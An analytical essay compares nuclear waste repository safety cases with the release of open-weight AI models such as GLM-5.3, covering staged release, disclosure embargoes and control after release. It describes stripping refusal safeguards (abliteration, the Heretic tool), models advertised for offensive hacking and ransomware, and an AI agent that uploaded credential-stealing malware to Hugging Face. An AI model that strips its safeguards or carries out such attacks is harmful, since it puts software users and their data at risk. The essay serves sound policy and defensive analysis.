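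Whether a model is below the threshold can therefore depend on how quickly a society repairs its software, and a model above the threshold can fall below it as defences improve. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no numbers for the threshold or its dimensions, and they recommend judging the dimensions together instead of testing each one separately.

They then sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the model crosses a preset threshold for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

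Making the threshold depend on society is reasonable, and most capability thresholds don't do it. But published weights reach every society at once. Suppose, in invented units, a release creates a risk of 6, and one country can absorb 8 but another only 4. The developer cannot publish the weights only in the first country. Repository regulators face a similar problem because some people live closer to the site or eat more local food than others, so regulators set limits for the most exposed group. If AI developers did the same, the least protected societies would determine the threshold, and few models that are very good at hacking would pass.

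Concordia AI and Z.ai present the GLM-5.3 release as a practical example of staged access. They write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Their source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, which could describe only the company's plans.

They do not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone either. A staged release is a yellow-zone measure, but this one ended with weights that anyone can download, as in the green zone. The two-week wait did not make the model less capable, and publication meant that people could run it in more places and more people could misuse it. Under the framework, only greater resilience could have justified publishing the weights.

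### Decisions in steps

A repository operator needs separate permission to build, operate and close the site, and updates the safety case at each step and periodically in between. Retrieving waste gets harder as the tunnels fill, but each canister commits only a small share of the waste. Onkalo will take about 33 canisters a year on average, so if Posiva found a serious fault while updating its safety case after ten years, about nine-tenths of the canisters would still be above ground.

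By 2 September, GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads, according to Noze. One set of compressed copies, which run on smaller machines, had reached 74,544.

| When a new assessment finds a problem | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Before a repository closes | The design, the limits on new waste, the date of closure, and waste already in place |
| After it closes | Land-use rules, records and warnings, or the waste itself through costly excavation |
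| Before a developer publishes weights | The training, the safeguards, who has access, and whether to publish |
| After it publishes them | Advice to defenders, the terms for later models, and any copies that their holders agree to update |

An API is more flexible than a repository tunnel because a developer can withdraw access within minutes. This makes the period before publication very useful for testing, but it also means that the developer goes from nearly full control to almost none on the day it publishes the weights. A repository, by contrast, becomes harder to reopen gradually.

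A developer could make that step smaller by publishing a weaker version first and watching what people do with it. GLM-5.3-Flash might have served this purpose, since it has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3. But TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the Flash weights together with the announcement. Z.ai released the larger model at about the same time, so it had no time to learn anything from the first release that could have changed the second.

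### A setting the developer can improve

An AI developer has an advantage over a repository operator in that it can help fix weaknesses in the environment its product enters. Z.ai could help repair the software that its model might be used to attack, even though it could not choose where the model would end up. Posiva could search for good rock, but it cannot remove a fault from the bedrock or postpone an ice age.

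It took some steps in this direction. At launch, it announced Open Source Shield, a scheme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work. It also has a public register of flaws that security teams have found. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *GLM-5.3*, reports that more than ten teams had been scanning real software since the release of GLM-5.2 and had sent flaws to China's national vulnerability databases. Most of this work must have come before the two-week wait, because the total was already public on launch day.

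Noze's earlier article *GLM-5.3* reports that the register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects on 18 August. Of these, 1,097 were of high or critical severity. Only 53 flaws, or about 2%, were public. The other 2,383 were still under embargo, meaning that the people who knew about them were keeping them secret to give maintainers time to write fixes, though some of these flaws may already have had fixes.

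The most useful number Z.ai could have published on 28 August was the share of serious flaws that maintainers had fixed and users had patched, because only fixes already installed count as passive protection.

### Fourteen days and ninety days

Two weeks is a familiar period in computer security. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, gives 14 days as the longest embargo for flaws reported to the lists it discusses. That limit applies to each flaw separately, but Z.ai's partners had found more than two thousand.

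In the same discussion, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security for several large open-source projects, writes that his projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days and that the large number of reports is overloading the process. If maintainers had received a report on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a 90-day embargo would have run until 12 November, 76 days after the weights came out.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even 90 days can be short. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview from April. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, or about 6%. Many of the reports were probably recent, and the true share may have been higher because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling the person who found it.

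The decay formula gives a rough idea of what different waits achieve. If maintainers repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* days, then

share still unrepaired after t days = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the half-life, *h*, is 30 days, which is probably optimistic. After 14 days, 72% of the flaws remain, and after 90 days, 12.5%. To repair 90% within 14 days, maintainers would need a half-life of about four days. Unlike an isotope's half-life, this one depends on people, so it could get shorter if AI also writes and tests the fixes, or longer if reports arrive faster than maintainers can check them. Noze cites an earlier search in which AI produced 759 software crashes. Researchers checked the crashes by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Users also have to install each fix, which takes more time.

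Some maintainers doubt that keeping flaws secret still helps. Coopersmith (2026) quotes Stanley as tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that somebody found with AI, and adds that other overwhelmed maintainers seem to agree. This argument is especially strong for flaws found with GLM-5.2, because anyone had been able to download that model since June. Waiting to publish GLM-5.3 protected people mainly against the new model's added abilities, such as turning more flaws into working attacks.

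Two weeks was therefore enough to test the model and warn some defenders, but almost certainly too short for most of the repairs. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview gained much more from the roughly four months between its announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

### Room to wait

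A longer delay would have achieved little if another developer had published an equally capable model in the meantime. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had already overtaken attempts to restrict access. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. At that pace, no developer can count on keeping an ability from the public for years.

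Z.ai could have chosen a wait between two weeks and several years. When it announced GLM-5.3, the rival open model Kimi K3 was far behind on ExploitBench. At the end of October, GLM-5.3 still held Irregular's record for an open model. Competition therefore seems to have allowed a wait of at least two months, though Z.ai could not have known this in August.

The wait also did less harm than it might seem, because Z.ai was selling access throughout. A longer wait would have hurt companies that cannot send confidential code to an outside server, including some of the defenders whom open weights help most. Concordia AI and Z.ai mention controlled downloads for approved users as an intermediate step. That would help these companies, although every additional copy increases the chance of a leak.

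Before the evaluation was finished, Z.ai also announced how long the wait would be. In Finland, by contrast, the regulator still has to inspect Onkalo before Posiva can place the first canister, however long that takes. A developer could set a similar condition and publish the weights once maintainers have repaired, say, 80% of the serious flaws its model has found, or after 90 days at the latest. The deadline would prevent a few slow projects from blocking the release indefinitely. It would also mean publishing while some known flaws were unrepaired, so the developer would have to report how many there were and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

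## Control after release, from repository markers to modified models on Hugging Face

After a developer publishes a model's weights, websites can still remove copies, governments can restrict trade, and police can investigate crimes. Repository rules allow little reliance on this kind of protection because institutions are unlikely to last as long as the waste. Institutions may well outlast the main danger from a released model, but they cannot reach copies on private machines.

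### How long guards and markers count

American disposal rules separate active control, such as guards and maintenance, from passive control, such as markers, archives and government ownership of the land. *Appendix C to Part 191* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets out EPA's assumptions, gives active control no credit beyond 100 years after disposal, but passive control can count for longer. EPA accepts that markers and records can deter persistent exploitation of a site and make accidental drilling less likely, as long as they survive and people understand them. A separate rule for WIPP, which Van Luik and colleagues quote, limits this credit to "several hundred years" and says it may shrink over time. Under both texts, an operator may never assume that markers rule out intrusion.

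A marker has to survive and make sense to whoever finds it. If, for illustration, it has a 90% chance of surviving each century and an independent 90% chance of remaining understandable, the chance that it still works after five centuries is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, the world's oldest known structure, is a little over 11,000 years old (Gaffney, 2024, *The thorny social problem of permanent nuclear waste storage*), and archaeologists still argue about what it was for.

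DOE claimed no credit for markers at WIPP beyond the first 100 years, because it could meet the safety standard without that credit. The credit would also have made little difference. DOE's assessment at the time assumed an average of eight intrusions over 10,000 years, and markers that worked perfectly from year 100 to year 700 would have prevented, on average, about half of one intrusion (8 × 600/9,900 ≈ 0.48). To claim the credit, DOE would have had to persuade EPA that people seven centuries from now could read the markers.

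Governments still preserve information about repositories. The United States has committed to keeping ownership of its disposal sites for spent fuel, high-level waste and transuranic waste, marking them and maintaining records. This costs little compared with building a repository, and it could prevent an accident in the early centuries, when the waste is most radioactive.

Finland will keep records too, but Posiva plans to leave nothing on the surface at Onkalo. Its spokesman Pasi Tuohimaa said in 2024 that "there will be no sign" of the facility. A marker can warn drillers, but it can also attract curious people. Leaving no marker therefore makes most sense where people have little reason to drill, and would be riskier in an oil field such as the one around WIPP.

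### One model removed, thousands left

Hugging Face, one of the main sites for sharing AI models, has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In July 2026, more than 6,500 of these models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Transformer. These tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration finds and disables the small part of a model's internal machinery that controls refusal. Heretic is a tool for removing safeguards.

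These models make up about 0.2% of the site. The count leaves out modified models without such tags, so the true number is probably higher. But some of the 6,500 may be too small or too old to be much use to an attacker.

Hugging Face's content policy restricts material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove material that violates the policy and suspend or close the uploader's account. But a model without refusals does not clearly break these rules, because it might be able to write ransomware on request even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

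In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had described as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by Audnai was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions to get the files. Audnai claims this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The web addresses of the two models differ only in the words "for offensive cyber" at the end.

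Some models openly described as offensive hacking tools also stayed up. The creators of one GLM-5.3 version describe it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and say they tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* offers a clearer approach. GitHub, a site for sharing software, judges an AI tool in context, including its makers' advertising, its documentation and the sites it links to. This is sensible because a security tester and a criminal may want the same file. The policy would probably catch the model that its creators had tested on ransomware, but it would be less effective against an uploader who says nothing about hacking.

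People who remove safeguards have a reasonable defence. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article, reports his claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. It also reports that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals look for flaws. But Woodward distinguishes between a criminal removing safeguards alone and a website offering the modified model to everyone. Removing one copy from a website may not stop a criminal who can modify a model alone, but it can hinder people who depend on finished copies.

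Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises to keep the site open to every model builder and says Nvidia can help improve its safety and model evaluation. He makes no specific promise about modified models. Nvidia can afford better moderation, but it sells the chips that run these models, so it has little commercial reason to host fewer of them.

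### What attackers are using

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerns synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. The link to open weights is direct because people altered the models to produce these images.

The evidence on hacking is more mixed. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The increase began in September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Resellers can give attackers access to closed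 models, and the agency does not estimate how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resellers. It also says the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

The timing is consistent with open models having contributed to the attacks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. As late as 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported no rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. But ready-made attack software was also spreading, so the timing alone cannot show whether open models or that software mattered more.

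Artex, the attack software that the NCSC mentions most prominently, also works with closed models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an Artex agent that uploaded a fake model to Hugging Face. The model contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, and fourteen seconds after the upload the program ran on the attacker's own machine and posted the attacker's data online. The data showed that the agent was using GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model. This attack is therefore evidence about AI in general. So is the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will very probably make attackers faster and more efficient.

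Tests of GLM-5.3 show that an open model could do serious damage. Fasano and colleagues found that it produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The web-hosting company Donweb's *GLM-5.3* gives the count as 50 of 410, compared with 56 for the closed Claude Mythos Preview. But Donweb reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

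The lack of a known disaster since GLM-5.3's release weakens the claim that publication would cause one immediately. But it is poor evidence that nobody has misused the model, because someone who runs it on a private machine leaves no record with a model provider. Investigators identified the model behind the Artex attack only because the agent leaked its own data. Companies that run closed models can check their logs for abuse, so closed models will probably be overrepresented among publicly known cases.

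### What institutions can still reach

A model that one website removes can reappear on another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Many had names such as "Test model", so a search for the person's name would not find them. A separate website listed the person each file imitated.

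Hosts could block exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, which software calculates from a file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this method would not catch altered copies.

Tracing methods can find altered copies too. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that a developer builds into the weights, either as a distinctive behaviour or as a faint pattern in the numbers. Watermarks that survive changes to the model and are also hard to notice are difficult to make. Researchers can also trace a model without a watermark by comparing its weights with those of other models, and they have reconstructed family trees of models this way. To do this for a private copy, however, they would first have to obtain the file.

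A model's ancestry does not show what people use it for. A customer-service version of GLM-5.3 and one for writing ransomware have the same parent, so a host would also have to test what each descendant does. Suppose Hugging Face ran an automatic test on all 3.27 million models, 6,500 of which broke its rules. If the test caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about 5,850 models correctly and 3,300 wrongly. Staff would then have to check more than 9,000 models, over a third of which broke no rules.

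It is much easier to search for malicious programs hidden inside model files than for a model's ability to write them, because a scanner can recognise a program from its code, while the ability is spread through the model's weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a researcher scanned every public model on the site in November and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled all five, but one copy remained available through another host, Ollama.

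Cloud companies can stop a model from running on their servers. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes Abliteration AI, a business that sells access to a modified GLM-5.3 without publishing the altered weights. If Abliteration AI rents its servers, the cloud company could cut off all its customers at once by closing its account. Closing accounts works best for very large models, which few people can run at home, but even then a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running.

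Governments can also use export controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive worked because the models were on servers that Anthropic controlled. A similar order to Z.ai would have had no effect on copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

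Khawam's article argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is a plausible chokepoint. Export controls have already expanded from chips to remote cloud computing, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Published weights are a much less promising target. A US rule of January 2025 covered some closed weights but exempted published ones, as the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains.

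The US government has reportedly considered trade restrictions on Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to an article in Lawfare. Liability would give American hosts a strong reason to remove models, including useful ones, but foreign sites could keep offering them. Export controls on open models would also do little about misuse within the United States, according to an article in Just Security.

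Of these measures, only better defences also protect against private copies. Because the attacks the NCSC describes exploit familiar weaknesses, ordinary security work should stop many of them. But Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, while a defender's agent could shut down a working hospital system by mistake.

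### Whether a safety case can count on institutions

The protection an institution provides depends on more than how long it lasts. For any kind of misuse,

share prevented = s × r × e

where *s* is the chance that the institution still exists and is willing to act, *r* is the share of misuse that passes through something it controls, and *e* is the share of that misuse it stops.

For guards at a repository, *r* is close to 1 because anyone drilling into the waste from above has to work on one piece of land. But *s* falls towards zero over thousands of years. A hundred years of perfect protection would cover only 1% of WIPP's 10,000-year regulatory period. If the main danger from a model lasted five years, the same protection would last twenty times as long as the danger, so the usual reason for disregarding institutions, that they do not last long enough, would not apply.

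A website may survive but still abandon a safety rule. If the chance of that is 10% each year, the chance that the rule is still in force after five years is 0.9^5, or 59%, even if the website is certain to survive. Policies can also become stricter, as Civitai's did under pressure from payment companies, but a developer cannot assume that the next change will help.

For released models, the larger problem is *r*. The invented figures below assume that the institutions are sure to exist and willing to act, so *s* is 1:

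| Who misuses the model | Share within reach (*r*) | Share of that stopped (*e*) | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs who use a public copy or pay for access | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Criminals who rent computers | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Skilled groups with private copies and their own computers | 0% | Not applicable | 0% |

Real figures could be very different, but the order is probably right. Hosts and cloud companies have the most influence over people who depend on others for a finished model or computing power, and the least over skilled people who don't depend on others for either. Police can still arrest someone who has used a private copy, and the threat of arrest may deter some people, but an arrest usually comes after the harm.

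A safety case could reasonably rely on institutions to reduce common kinds of misuse, such as fraud or simple hacking by amateurs. If a website stops 40% of these crimes, fewer people become victims. But the safety case should rely little, if at all, on institutions to prevent a catastrophe that one skilled group could cause with a private copy, because that group is the least likely to need a public website. EPA similarly holds that markers may make intrusion into a repository less likely but can never rule it out.

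Even limited credit for Hugging Face's controls should rest on evidence. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories connected with the Artex attack on the same day, which is good evidence that it can act quickly against malicious files. The evidence that it can control modified models is much weaker, because it removed one but left up many like it without explaining the difference. A developer that wanted to rely on the site could first ask it to commit to a written rule, then measure how many test uploads it catches and how quickly. The safety case could include the measured result for a stated period, perhaps two years, but would have to be adequate without it afterwards.

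Two years of moderation would protect less against biological misuse than against hacking, because biological defences take longer to build. A model's advice on biological weapons could stay dangerous long after a website changes its policy.

DOE showed that WIPP met the standard without counting on markers after the first century, so any protection they provide after that is extra. A developer could report its estimate of harm in a similar way, first without any help from hosts, cloud companies or export controls, and then with it. If the release is acceptable only with that help, the developer should name the institutions the safety case relies on and show that they have agreed to do what it assumes.
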